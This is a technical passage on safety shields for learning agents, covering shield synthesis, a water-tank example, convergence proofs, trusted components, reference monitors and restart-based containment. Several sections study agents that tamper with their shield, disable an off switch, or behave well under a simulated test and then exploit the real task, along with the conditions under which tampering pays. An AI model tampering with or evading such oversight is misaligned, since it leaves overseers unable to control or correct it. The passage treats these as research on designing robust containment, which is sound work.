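$$(Q \setminus F_A) \cap \mathrm{Pre}^{\exists}(W) \cap \mathrm{Pre}^1(W \cup (X \setminus F_A)).$$

$\mathrm{Pre}^{\exists}(W)$ contains the positions from which at least one move leads into $W$. The algorithm builds $W$ outwards from the goal and from positions it has already found to be winning. The system may now wait only where a path towards the goal still exists, even if the environment has to take some of the steps. The resulting strategy always follows such a path.

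The strategy is certain to be non-conflicting if every run that achieves the guarantee also satisfies the assumption. This condition is not necessary, but the algorithm can check it in advance. If some part of the assumption fails the check, the engineer adds that part to the system's guarantees and solves the game again.

The new algorithm's worst-case number of symbolic steps grows at the same rate as the usual algorithm's, but its strategies are larger. For a maze with 3 columns and 20 rows, slugs took 21 seconds to return a 64-state strategy that blocked the obstacle, while the new algorithm took 201 seconds and returned 5,799 states. When the obstacle could jump over the robot, so that the assumption could no longer fail, the slugs strategy had 3,926 states and the new algorithm's had 6,000.

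The method assumes an environment flexible enough to use whatever path the system leaves open. Majumdar and colleagues point out that an obstacle that must return to its first corner to recharge would still be blocked.

### Applying the method to a sensor

The non-conflicting condition concerns liveness assumptions, but "the sensor always works" is a safety assumption, so the condition does not protect it if an engineer leaves it in that form. Majumdar and colleagues also ran both algorithms on three benchmarks without liveness assumptions, and both returned the same strategy wherever a solution existed.

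The closest liveness assumption is that readings arrive infinitely often. This is too weak for the tank, which needs a reading at least every second step. If the agent blanks two readings in a row and none afterwards, the assumption holds, but the tank may already have overflowed.

The engineer can instead store one bit that starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 if a reading is missing. A run then satisfies the safety assumption exactly when it visits positions where the bit is 1 infinitely often, which is the form the method accepts. A second bit works the same way and records whether the level has certainly been safe. The method assumes that the system sees the current position, so the game has to use belief sets.

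If the shield can stop the agent from covering the sensor, the usual algorithm declares every position winning, including those where the tank has already overflowed. The new algorithm excludes those positions because no path leads from them back to the goal. Its winning belief sets are the five from the earlier analysis, so the tank level stays safe. But the strategy may still cover the sensor after an exact reading, which permanently breaks the assumption. The advance check detects this because a run with one missing reading can achieve the guarantee without satisfying the assumption. The engineer therefore adds the sensor's bit to the guarantees, and the new shield never lets the agent cover the sensor.

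The method works less well if the agent can cover the sensor without permission. Under a non-conflicting strategy, the assumption must remain achievable after every possible beginning of a run, including those in which the environment player has already broken it. After the first missing reading, nothing can make the assumption true again, so no strategy is non-conflicting. This holds even if a spring limits the agent to one missing reading at a time, although a shield can keep the tank safe in that case.

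### Making the sensor part of the guarantee

For the tank, the 2019 method ends up moving the sensor's integrity from the assumption to the guarantee. An engineer can do this directly, without liveness properties, by counting every state with a forgeable sensor as unsafe, as in the earlier safety game. The table compares this specification with three others, using strict implication wherever a specification has an assumption.

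| Specification | Cover needs the shield's permission | Agent can cover, but a spring prevents two missing readings in a row | Agent can cover without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe level if no reading is ever missing | Can overflow after a cover | Can overflow after a cover | Can overflow after a cover |
| Safe level and no missing readings | Always safe, no covers | No shield | No shield |
| Safe level, with no assumption | Always safe, covers only after an exact reading | Always safe | No shield |
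| Safe level if two readings in a row are never missing | Can overflow after two covers | Always safe | Can overflow after two covers |

In the middle column, the tank can survive a blanked reading. But no shield can meet a requirement that the sensor work, because the agent can blank a reading without the shield's approval.

The last row resembles *k-resilience*, which Bloem and colleagues describe as a way to tolerate temporary failures. A $k$-resilient system meets its guarantees if at most $k$ violations of the safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for it to recover. If each missing reading counts as one violation, the tank can tolerate $k = 1$ with a single exact reading in between, but not $k = 2$, because the two missing readings may be consecutive.

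With the spring in place, "two readings in a row are never missing" is a fact about the equipment that an engineer can test. The same assumption is unsafe if the shield controls the cover, because the shield can allow two missing readings in a row and escape its obligations again. Engineers therefore have to establish what can make an assumption fail before they write it into the specification.

If the agent can cover the sensor without limit, changing the specification doesn't make the tank safe. The solver finds a shield only for the two specifications that are satisfied even when the tank overflows.

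## Minimal interference and convergence of learning

A shield that allowed only "open" at level 2 of the five-level tank would be safe, but it would leave the agent no choice. Besides safety, papers on shielding therefore usually prove *minimal interference*, which means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. They also usually prove that a learning algorithm still converges on a best policy with the shield attached. Both proofs change when the agent can affect the shield. The worked examples in this section don't come from a published source, but each takes only a few lines to check.

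### One most permissive shield

Alshiekh and colleagues prove minimal interference by constructing a plant in which the blocked action would be dangerous. The plant picks uniformly at random from the moves that the abstraction permits. The shield blocks an action only if the environment player could then force a violation within finitely many steps. The constructed plant takes those steps with positive probability, whatever the learner does later. A shield that allowed the action would therefore be unsafe for at least one plant that fits the abstraction.

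The shield is minimal only relative to its model, since the action it blocks may be harmless in the real plant. In the enlarged game, the constructed plant also includes an agent that uses its unfiltered influences at random. A shield that refuses "calibrate" is minimal among shields that must be safe with such an agent, but the refusal adds no safety if the real agent would never misuse the sensor.

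With full observation, the most permissive shield is also unique. Every safe shield allows only actions that keep the game in the winning region, so a shield that allows every action at least one of them allows also keeps the game there.

### Several maximal shields

This argument can fail when the shield doesn't observe everything. Suppose the shield is preemptive and the agent can hide which of the allowed commands it picked. The agent can also cover the sensor without permission, but the spring still prevents two missing readings in a row. After an exact reading of 2, the shield has three options:

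| Allowed at reading 2 | Possible levels if the next reading is missing | Safe command then |
|---|---|---|
| open | 2, 3 | close |
| close | 1, 2 | open |
| open, close | 1, 2, 3 | none |

Always choosing the first option is safe, and so is always choosing the second, but a shield that allows both can end up with no safe command. Each of the two safe shields is *maximal*, because it can't allow anything more without becoming unsafe. Neither is the most permissive, because each allows something the other forbids. The four-state plant of Meira-Góes and colleagues had two incomparable supervisors for a similar reason.

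In supervisory control, the union of two controllable specifications is controllable, but the union of two observable specifications $K_1$ and $K_2$ may not be observable. Observability requires permitted strings that look alike to allow the same next events, and a string from $K_1$ may look like a string from $K_2$ but allow different next events in the union. In the tank, a hidden "open" and a hidden "close" look the same when the next reading is missing, but they require opposite commands.

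### Normality under attack

*Normality* is a stricter condition that restores uniqueness. It compares permitted strings with forbidden ones and requires that they never look alike. Wakaiki and colleagues extend it to attacks. With $K$, $L$, $P$ and the list of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ as before, a specification is normal under attack if

$$A(P(w)) \cap A'(P(w')) = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } w \in K,\; w' \in L \setminus K,\; A, A' \in \mathcal{A}.$$

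If a specification is normal under attack, no report can come from both a permitted string and a forbidden one, even if different attacks produced it. The union of two normal specifications is also normal. If $w$ belongs to $K_1$ and the union forbids $w'$, then $K_1$ also forbids $w'$, so the normality of $K_1$ ensures that the two strings never produce the same report. Wakaiki and colleagues also prove that if a controllable specification is normal under attack, it is observable under attack, so a supervisor can enforce it.

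Normality can be too strict to be useful. In the tank with hidden commands, a run that has reached level 3 looks the same before and after a hidden "open". If the specification permits the run, normality requires it to permit the "open" too, and the tank can overflow. Requiring normality would therefore rule out every safe shield for this tank, including at least two maximal ones.

Wakaiki and colleagues consider a list of possible attacks that erase or replace symbols. They require that every controllable event always produces a report and that no other event can produce the same report, even under a different attack on the list. Every specification that is controllable and observable under attack is then also normal, and a most permissive supervisor exists if a supervisor can enforce any part of the specification. The attacker may still erase or confuse all the other events, including every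 level reading.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the paper's earlier example of a plant that cycles through $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the supervisor can disable $c$ but never observes it, so the theorem doesn't apply. Under either of the two attacks alone, a supervisor can still enforce the whole specification, which is then the largest solution.

Belief sets give a similar criterion for shields. If the shield has sound memory and always knows which allowed command the agent chose, its belief set depends only on past commands and readings, not on which other commands it would have allowed. The game on belief sets is then an ordinary safety game with a single winning region, so there is a single most permissive shield. Forged or missing readings enlarge the belief sets but don't affect this argument. Overrides don't affect it either, as long as the belief set includes every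 level an override could cause.

A post-posed shield meets the criterion because it issues the final command. A preemptive shield needs a report of which action the agent chose, and the agent may be able to hide or forge that report.

### Learning with a fixed shield

The plant and the shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process for a learner that sees the shield's state. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that converges on such processes in general also converges with the shield attached. This requires that the shield's rule for replacing unsafe actions not change over time. If the shield picks replacements at random, the probabilities must stay fixed for each state and each ranking of actions that the agent submits. Könighofer and colleagues state the same condition.

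Learning can converge to a poor policy if an overly strict shield blocks the best safe one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a "perfect" filter, the best policy in the filtered plant earns as much as the best safe policy in the original one. Such a filter changes an action only if the action could take the plant out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe. The theorem assumes that the filter doesn't change over time and that every run starts inside the safe set.

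They tested this on a simulated car with two tasks and five training runs per method. A filter that checked by simulation whether the car could still stop safely had no violations. A neural approximation of that filter had some, but fewer than the two baselines. The policies trained with either filter reached a final reward at least as high as the baselines.

This result requires a unique largest safe set. In the tank example with hidden commands, learning can converge under either maximal shield, but an agent rewarded for high water would receive more reward under the shield that opens the valve at level 2.

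### When tampering is the best policy

Learning can still converge when the agent can overwrite the shield's memory and so change what the shield blocks, provided the state includes the shield's sensor, memory and actuator. The same state and action then always lead to the same probabilities for the next state, so the enlarged system is still a Markov decision process, even though overwriting the memory seems to violate the condition that the shield be fixed. The policy that learning converges on may include tampering.

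Suppose that obeying the shield pays 1 at every step. Tampering takes one step, which pays −1, and every later step pays 1.5. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*. The two policies then have the values

$$V_{\text{obey}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{tamper}} = -1 + \frac{1.5\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Tampering is better when $2.5\gamma > 2$, which means when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.8.

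| Discount factor | Obey | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 147.5 |

If tampering is a filtered influence, as with "calibrate", a shield from the enlarged game can block it, and the agent earns 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. If tampering is unfiltered, the agent can learn to do it, but a shield built from a winning strategy for a game that includes this influence still keeps the tank safe.

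Permanent tampering also complicates the convergence proof. Standard proofs require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, but after one act of tampering it can never return to the states where the shield is intact. Training would have to consist of many episodes, with someone restoring the shield before each one.

Shields that learn are harder to fit into this framework. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues keeps adapting to new data, so a state that fully described it would have to include the growing dataset and would never repeat. A lemma in *RECREG* (2026) shows that Q-learning, a standard algorithm described below, still converges when the shield changes over time, if the effect of those changes vanishes in the limit. An agent that can keep changing the shield can prevent the effect from vanishing.

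### Algorithms that ignore corrections

Some learning algorithms don't converge on the policy with the highest reward when something else changes their actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021) study this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, using a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which adds a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the plant executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This function can represent a shield or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

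The algorithms differ in how they value the next state. *Q-learning* values it as if the best action will follow, even if a supervisor would replace that action. It converges on the policy that would be best if no actions were replaced. *Sarsa* uses the next action, either the one the policy picks ("virtual Sarsa") or the one the plant executes ("empirical Sarsa"). Virtual Sarsa converges on the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa takes later corrections into account but ignores the current one, and it may have no solution to converge on. *Evolution strategies* try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward, so they account for every correction.

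In one experiment, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one. Completing the real task gives a reward of 2 and exploiting a flaw in it gives 3, while the same actions in the simulation give 0 and 1. Before the real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which gives a reward of −3. In another experiment, the agent can disable its off switch. In a third, it can drink whisky, which gives a small reward but makes many later actions random.

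| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploits | exploits | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | exploits | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploits | exploits | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | real | completes | exploits | yes | no |

The first experiment gave the same policies in all 100 training runs. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the real task and kept getting caught. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation, so the supervisor let it exploit the real task. These 2021 results come from very small problems, and the convergence proofs cover only learners that store their values in a table, so they don't show how a large neural network would behave.

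They also don't show that Q-learning is safe to use with a shield the agent can tamper with. The proof requires the plant to execute every action in every state infinitely often, but a shield that always blocks "open" at level 3 prevents this. Suppose the 1.5 in the reward example comes from an action that the shield blocks until the agent has tampered. If the learner updates only the value of the executed action, as Könighofer and colleagues recommend, the blocked action keeps its initial value while the shield is intact. At a discount factor of 0.9, the learner tampers if that initial value is 0, but if it is 15, which exceeds the 12.5 from tampering, the learner proposes the blocked action forever and the shield replaces it each time.

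Alshiekh and colleagues also allow the learner to credit the reward to the action it proposed. Q-learning then treats the shield as part of the environment and learns to tamper whenever tampering increases its return. Langlois and Everitt likewise note that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the learner recorded the action it had intended.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws their model to make clear that the agent decides before it can observe the modification. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, extend it to drones that have incomplete observations and use neural networks with a memory of past observations. In simulation, a temporary override disturbed this memory and made collisions more likely after the network regained control. Three networks also received information about the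 override, and the best of them reduced these collisions by 74%. This fits Alshiekh and colleagues' requirement that the learner see the shield's state.

Penalizing the agent for each correction can give it another reason to tamper with the shield. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that many policies may avoid interventions equally well without doing the task. In its example, a supervisor stops a spacecraft that descends too fast near the ground, and a learner trained only to avoid being stopped stays away from the ground altogether. By the same reasoning, an agent that was able to blind the supervisor could avoid interventions by doing so.

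### Doing without a theory of motives

The safety proof doesn't depend on any of these differences between learners. A shield that wins the enlarged game is safe against the worst use of every unfiltered influence, so it is safe with every policy, including those the agent has no reason to follow. In the reward example, tampering doesn't increase the agent's return at a discount factor of 0.7, but a learner may still try it while exploring.

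A theory of the agent's motives could make a shield less strict, or make one possible where none exists. If the agent can cover the tank's sensor without limit, no shield is safe with every policy. The ordinary shield would be enough for an agent that never covered the sensor, so an engineer who was sure the agent would never do so could remove that move from the game. Hu and colleagues' robot saved time at crossings because its policy relied on a similar assumption about the other agent, but the policy sometimes failed when the assumption was false.

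Such an assumption is hard to justify for a learning agent. If the reward for each step after tampering were 1.6 instead of 1.5, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to about 0.77. Deterrence is also sensitive to the discount factor. To deter tampering, the reward for the tampering step would have to be below −3.5 at a discount factor of 0.9, and below −48.5 at 0.99. The evolution strategy also showed that good behaviour in tests is not reliable evidence of what an agent will do later.

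Engineers can still use a guess about the agent's motives to choose between shields that are all safe. In the tank with hidden commands, they might pick the shield that opens the valve at level 2 because they expect the agent to prefer a high water level. If they are wrong, the agent earns less reward, but the tank stays safe.

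## The part that must stay out of the agent's reach

A shield that wins the enlarged game keeps the tank safe whatever the agent wants, but the proof assumes that the device running the shield works. If the agent can reach that device, an engineer can add it to the model and solve the game again, but then another device has to run the new strategy. This regress argument and the tank results in this section don't come from a published source, though each takes only a few lines to check.

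### The regress

The argument has four steps:

1. A winning strategy is only a rule. It protects the tank if a device receives the readings, applies the rule and sends the commands.
2. The game takes this device for granted, because the system player always issues the command that the strategy prescribes.
3. If the agent can alter the device in a way that the model leaves out, the proof doesn't apply to the real system.
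4. If the model includes the alteration and the new game has a winning strategy, a device has to run that strategy too, and step 2 applies to it.

However often the engineer enlarges the game, the proof still assumes something about the equipment that it doesn't establish.

Redundant equipment changes the assumption about what the agent can't corrupt, but doesn't remove it. Suppose three controllers follow the same fixed rule, each with an accurate reading, and the agent can corrupt any one of them. Water enters the tank through three parallel pipes, one for each pair of controllers. Each pipe has two valves in a row, and each controller in the pair operates one. Water flows only if at least two controllers order "open", so a single corrupted controller can't change the outcome. The proof no longer requires any particular controller to be intact, but it does require sound plumbing and an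 agent that can corrupt only one controller.

Such a regress does little harm if each round leaves a smaller *trusted part*, the components that the proof assumes the agent can't affect. The enlarged game shrank the trusted part for "calibrate" by proving that the sensor stays accurate. With the protected float switch, the trusted part is one switch, a rule with one input, the valve and the wiring between them. A float and a lever could apply that rule without a computer.

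A round is not guaranteed to shrink the trusted part. Belief sets and non-conflicting strategies, for example, can take up much more storage than the simpler strategies they replace. All of that storage has to be protected, so the engineer should compare the trusted parts before and after the round. If the list of trusted components keeps shrinking, it must eventually stop, because it is finite. It stops either at a part that engineers protect by other means or when no trusted part is left.

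### When the agent can override everything

Suppose the agent can override every command at every step. The shield's readings and memory then make no difference, because its commands have no reliable effect. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of safe states, and let $\mathrm{Post}(s, a)$ contain every state that action $a$ can lead to from $s$. In an ordinary safety game with full observation, the algorithm starts with $W_0 = \mathcal{S}$ and repeatedly computes

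$$W_{i+1} = \{s \in W_i : \mathrm{Post}(s, a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some } a\}.$$

If the agent chooses every action, "some" becomes "every". The algorithm starts with $C_0 = \mathcal{S}$ and computes

$$C_{i+1} = \{s \in C_i : \mathrm{Post}(s, a) \subseteq C_i \text{ for every } a\}.$$

When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set $C$ is *closed*, meaning that no action and no move by the environment player leads out of it. It is also the largest closed set of safe states, since a state in any other such set passes the test every time. The plant is safe from every state in $C$ without a shield. From any other safe state, the agent can cause a violation if the environment player cooperates. A shield therefore adds nothing in this case, because it can't protect the states outside $C$, which are the only ones that need it.

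For the five-level tank, the first pass removes levels 1 and 3 and the second removes level 2, which leaves no states. Adding more safe levels only delays this, because every pass removes the lowest and highest remaining levels.

Changing the plant can help. If an overflow pipe keeps the water from rising above level 3, and the outlet is too high for the tank to drain below level 1, levels 1 to 3 form a closed set. The tank is then safe whatever the agent does with the valve, provided the agent can't block the overflow pipe or lower the outlet.

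Security theory has the same limiting case. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) gives exact conditions for enforcing a policy when a monitor can prevent only some actions. If the monitor can't prevent any actions, the only policies that hold are those the system would have obeyed anyway.

The algorithm also shows how long the agent needs to cause a violation. From a state that drops out in pass $i$, even an agent with full control needs at least $i$ steps, which is one step for levels 1 and 3 and two steps for level 2. A trusted part that regains control within that time could still protect the tank.

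### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a *reference monitor*, which is computer security's name for the trusted part. The monitor must check every attempt by a program or user to access a file or other resource. It must also be tamperproof and small enough for people to verify.

These requirements correspond to parts of the shield's proof. A tamperproof monitor keeps its program and memory intact, as the proof assumes for $\lambda$, $\delta$ and the stored state. Checking every access corresponds to the premise that the plant executes only actions the shield has allowed or substituted. The size limit concerns whether the device really computes the strategy, which the synthesis algorithm can't check. The requirements don't cover the accuracy of a water-level reading. A file system can look up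 a file's owner in its own records, but a shield has to get the level from a sensor in the plant.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, includes the integrity requirement in a theory of monitoring. He studies mechanisms that watch the steps of a program, the *target*, and stop it before it violates a policy. These mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. Each one simulates an automaton alongside the target, much as a shield tracks its safety automaton.

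Schneider then explains that this assumes the automaton's input matches what the target really does and the automaton follows its own transition function. He points out that a target that corrupts the simulation can subvert the enforcement. The remedy is isolation, for example by preventing the target from writing to the automaton's state and transitions. In the enlarged game, isolation makes $O$, the set of outside changes to the shield's memory, empty at every step.

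Isolating the automaton isn't enough if the target can reach the components that supply its input. Schneider describes an optimization in which a filter forwards only the steps that would change the automaton's state, which saves time because most memory accesses don't change it. A target that corrupts the filter can then defeat the monitor without touching the automaton. It is also hard to be sure that the monitor sees every relevant step. A policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file works only if someone has identified every way to send a message, including obscure ones deep inside the target.

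Schneider also assumes that the monitor can stop the target. His example of where this fails is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. A monitor can't enforce this rule because it can halt the program but not the clock. Halting the agent doesn't stop the water either, so the tank's trusted part must also be able to operate the valve.

According to Schneider, if a policy concerns the events at a single component, that component can enforce it, and nobody has to trust the rest of the system. The float switch and its rule are an example. For control-flow integrity, the trusted part is the program's code and the registers that the inserted checks use.

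### Restarting before the agent can do damage

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, assume that an attacker can take complete control of the controller's software until a separate hardware timer restarts the computer, which then loads a clean copy. The design relies on physical inertia, since even an attacker with full control needs time to overheat a warehouse or crash a helicopter.

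After each restart, the network and debugging connections stay off during the *secure execution interval*. In this interval, a *safety controller* keeps the plant stable while a search program calculates how long the plant would stay safe if an attacker took over. The computer sends the resulting restart time to the timer, which accepts one value and ignores later ones until it has restarted the computer. The connections open and the main controller starts only after the timer is set. If the plant is too close to the boundary of its safe region for any restart time to be safe, the safety controller stays in charge and moves the plant away from the boundary first.

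An earlier version of the work, *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017), states the condition as a theorem. $\mathcal{S}$ is again the set of safe states. $\mathcal{R}$ contains the *recoverable* states, from which the safety controller (SC) can keep the plant safe forever. UC stands for an untrusted controller. $\mathrm{Reach}_{=T}(x, C)$ is the set of states the plant can be in after exactly $T$ units of time under controller $C$, starting from $x$, and $\mathrm{Reach}_{\le T}(x, C)$ contains the states it can be in at any time up to then. If a reboot takes $T_r$, the timer can safely restart the computer after a time $\delta$ if, for some fixed recovery time $T_\alpha$,

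$$\mathrm{Reach}_{\le \delta + T_r}(x, \mathrm{UC}) \subseteq \mathcal{S},$$

$$\mathrm{Reach}_{\le T_\alpha}(\mathrm{Reach}_{=\delta + T_r}(x, \mathrm{UC}), \mathrm{SC}) \subseteq \mathcal{S},$$

$$\mathrm{Reach}_{=T_\alpha}(\mathrm{Reach}_{=\delta + T_r}(x, \mathrm{UC}), \mathrm{SC}) \subseteq \mathcal{R}.$$

In the proof, the first condition rules out a violation before the reboot is complete, and the second rules one out during the recovery period that follows. After that the plant is in $\mathcal{R}$, where the safety controller can keep it safe for as long as necessary. The safety controller gives up control only when it has found a new restart time that meets the conditions, so the same argument applies to every cycle.

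Nobody knows in advance what the attacker will do, so the search program calculates where the plant could go under every possible setting of the actuators. As in the limiting case, the plant must stay safe under every action, but only until the safety controller is running again. The calculation may include states that the plant can't reach, which makes the restart earlier than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

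Abdi and colleagues build the safety controller from a linear model of the plant, $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the control input. An optimization program finds a matrix $K$ for the control rule $u = Kx$ and a matrix $P$ such that $x^T P x$ always decreases when the plant follows that rule. A plant that starts with $x^T P x < 1$ therefore stays inside that region, and the program chooses $P$ so that every state in the region is safe. The region corresponds to the winning region in a safety game.

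### A tank with a restart timer

The five-level tank is too small for this design. At level 2, an attacker with full control needs two steps to cause a violation, so the tank can survive only one step without its shield. If the reboot uses that step, the agent can never act.

Suppose instead that levels 1 to 11 are safe, the sensor is accurate and a reboot takes two steps. During the reboot, the valve keeps the last setting the agent gave it. From level 6, the water can reach level 1 or 11 after five steps, and the safety controller can still keep the water at a safe level from there. The agent can therefore control the valve for three steps, which leaves two for the reboot.

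| Level when the safety controller hands over | Steps the tank can survive | Steps for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 or 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 or 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 or 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 or 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 11 | 0 | 0 |

During its own steps, the agent may do anything with the valve. This design limits how long the agent can act, rather than checking every action as an ordinary shield does. If the water stays at level 10, the safety controller never hands control to the agent, so the tank remains safe but the agent can't do its job.

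In this tank, the agent can take full control in every cycle, for any number of cycles, because each new turn begins only when the tank has enough room. The earlier tanks could withstand only a fixed number of overrides.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem of Abdi and colleagues depends on these assumptions about the equipment:

| Assumption | What an agent could do if it failed |
|---|---|
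| The original software isn't malicious, though it may have security flaws | Act during the secure execution interval |
| The clean copy is in read-only memory | Replace the safety controller for all later cycles |
| The attacker can't affect the timer | Postpone the restart until after the damage |
| The sensors report true values and the actuators obey | Mislead or override the safety controller |
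| Attackers need an external connection, and all connections are off during the interval | Change the restart time before it reaches the timer |

The guarantee also requires a correct model of the plant. It holds even if the attacker replaces readings and commands inside the software, because the restart removes those changes. It doesn't cover someone who jams a sensor from outside.

A learning agent already runs on the computer, so it doesn't need a network connection. The design can still contain the agent if it is part of the main controller and none of its code runs during the secure execution interval. The first assumption then has to hold only for the software that runs in that interval. The theorem allows the main controller to be hostile from the moment it starts, so the agent may save what it has learned and load it after a restart, as long as the safety controller and the search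 program never read that data.

Lasting changes to a sensor are more dangerous. If the agent can use its turn to send the "calibrate" command, and the new settings survive a restart, the safety controller will start with false readings. The engineer can prevent this by having each restart reset the sensor or by keeping the settings out of the agent's reach.

Abdi and colleagues assumed that the copy stored in read-only memory can't change while the system runs. Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling Secure Boot for Real-Time Restart-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that existing restart designs can't stop an adversary from changing the operating system or application code so that the attack persists after a reboot. They add a secure boot mechanism to restore the system. A system with rewritable storage needs something like secure boot, which then becomes another part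 that must be trusted.

### Helicopter and warehouse tests

Abdi and colleagues tested the design on a laboratory helicopter fixed to a stand and on a simulated warehouse. The helicopter's fans must not hit the table below, and the warehouse temperature must stay between 20 and 30 °C. The timer was a cheap microcontroller connected to the main computer's restart pin.

In the first helicopter test, the attacker shut down the main controller at a random moment. In the second, it replaced the sensor readings inside the software. In the third, it turned off the fans as soon as the secure execution interval ended. The helicopter never hit the table, though under the third attack it made no progress on its route because the computer spent most of its time rebooting or recovering. In the warehouse test, it was 45 °C outside and the attacker turned on both heaters, but the computer restarted before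 the room reached 30 °C. These few attacks are better evidence for the implementation than for the theorem, which has to cover every attack.

A later article, *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2018), compares restarts with a method that uses TrustZone, a feature of some ARM processors that divides the computer into a secure and a non-secure side. The safety controller and the search program run on the secure side, which can interrupt the non-secure side at any scheduled time, so the computer doesn't have to reboot. *Availability* is the share of time the main controller runs.

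| Plant | Longest time it can survive an attacker | Availability with restarts | Availability with TrustZone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 1.23 s | 51.2% | 85.1% |
| Warehouse | 6,235 s | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A reboot takes 0.39 seconds, a large part of the time the helicopter can survive without control, while switching between TrustZone's two sides takes less than 12 microseconds. The main controller can therefore work in states where the helicopter would not survive a reboot, which enlarges its operating region by 234%. The 2017 version reports 64.3% availability for the helicopter with restarts, but this isn't comparable with the 234% because that version weights common states more heavily and assumes weaker motors.

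The TrustZone design has more trusted components than the restart design. Its proof relies on the processor's isolation features and the software that manages the secure and non-secure sides, whereas the restart design needed a timer and a clean reboot. An attacker on the non-secure side can also stay there and keep the plant from doing anything useful. Abdi and colleagues therefore add occasional restarts, which their prototype triggers with a probability of 0.1% per interval.

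Restarting at fixed times, without calculating how long the plant can survive, gives only a probability. Let $P(t)$ be the probability that an attacker causes damage within time $t$ of a clean start. With a restart every $\delta$, Abdi and colleagues give the new probability as

$$\hat P(t) = \hat P(k\delta) + (1 - \hat P(k\delta))\,P(t - k\delta), \qquad k = \lfloor t/\delta \rfloor.$$

If the attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding in each period, the probability of damage within 20 periods is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Restarts can make damage more likely. In one example, successful attacks cluster around 30 and 350 time units after a start, so restarting every 20 units repeatedly exposes the system to the earliest attacks in the first cluster. The formula holds only if the chance of success stays the same in every period, but an agent that remembers its failures may do better each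 time.

Other work connects restarts with the synthesis methods behind shields. In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues use a finite abstraction of a nonlinear plant to synthesize a verified controller. This controller permits safe restarts and lets an unverified controller, such as a neural network, pursue the main task. They address software faults, not attacks. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) describes several architectures of this kind in one mathematical model, derives conditions under which a control policy is safe, and tests the method on the lateral control of a Boeing 747.

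### An agent computed by its environment

Restart-based design keeps a small part of the system outside the attacker's reach, while theories of embedded agents assume that no part is outside. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls a theory "dualistic" if its agent stands outside the environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. The shield in the original safety game is dualistic in this sense. An embedded agent, by contrast, is smaller than its environment and made of similar parts. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the environment as a computation that simulates the agent, and measures what the agent can do relative to that environment.

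*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) formally defines the best agent that runs inside its environment. The definition begins with an agent whose program and memory the environment can rewrite. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment decides what that program will actually be. A separate computer runs this first agent. In the final version, the environment runs the agent, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

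Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's program and memory at step $t$, and let $\rho$ give the probability that the environment produces $\pi_t$ after a given history. The function $u$ assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each history, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1. The value of a history $\pi_{<t}$ is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

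The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among all programs up to a fixed length. The designers choose $\pi_1$, and the environment determines everything after that. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between the agent and the environment may soon blur or disappear, and that $\pi_t$ can then stand for any part of the environment relevant to the utility function.

In one example, the environment is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and the agent starts as a small square of cells. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside the agent, its "heart", survives. Patterns that move in from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one that keeps it intact for the longest expected time.

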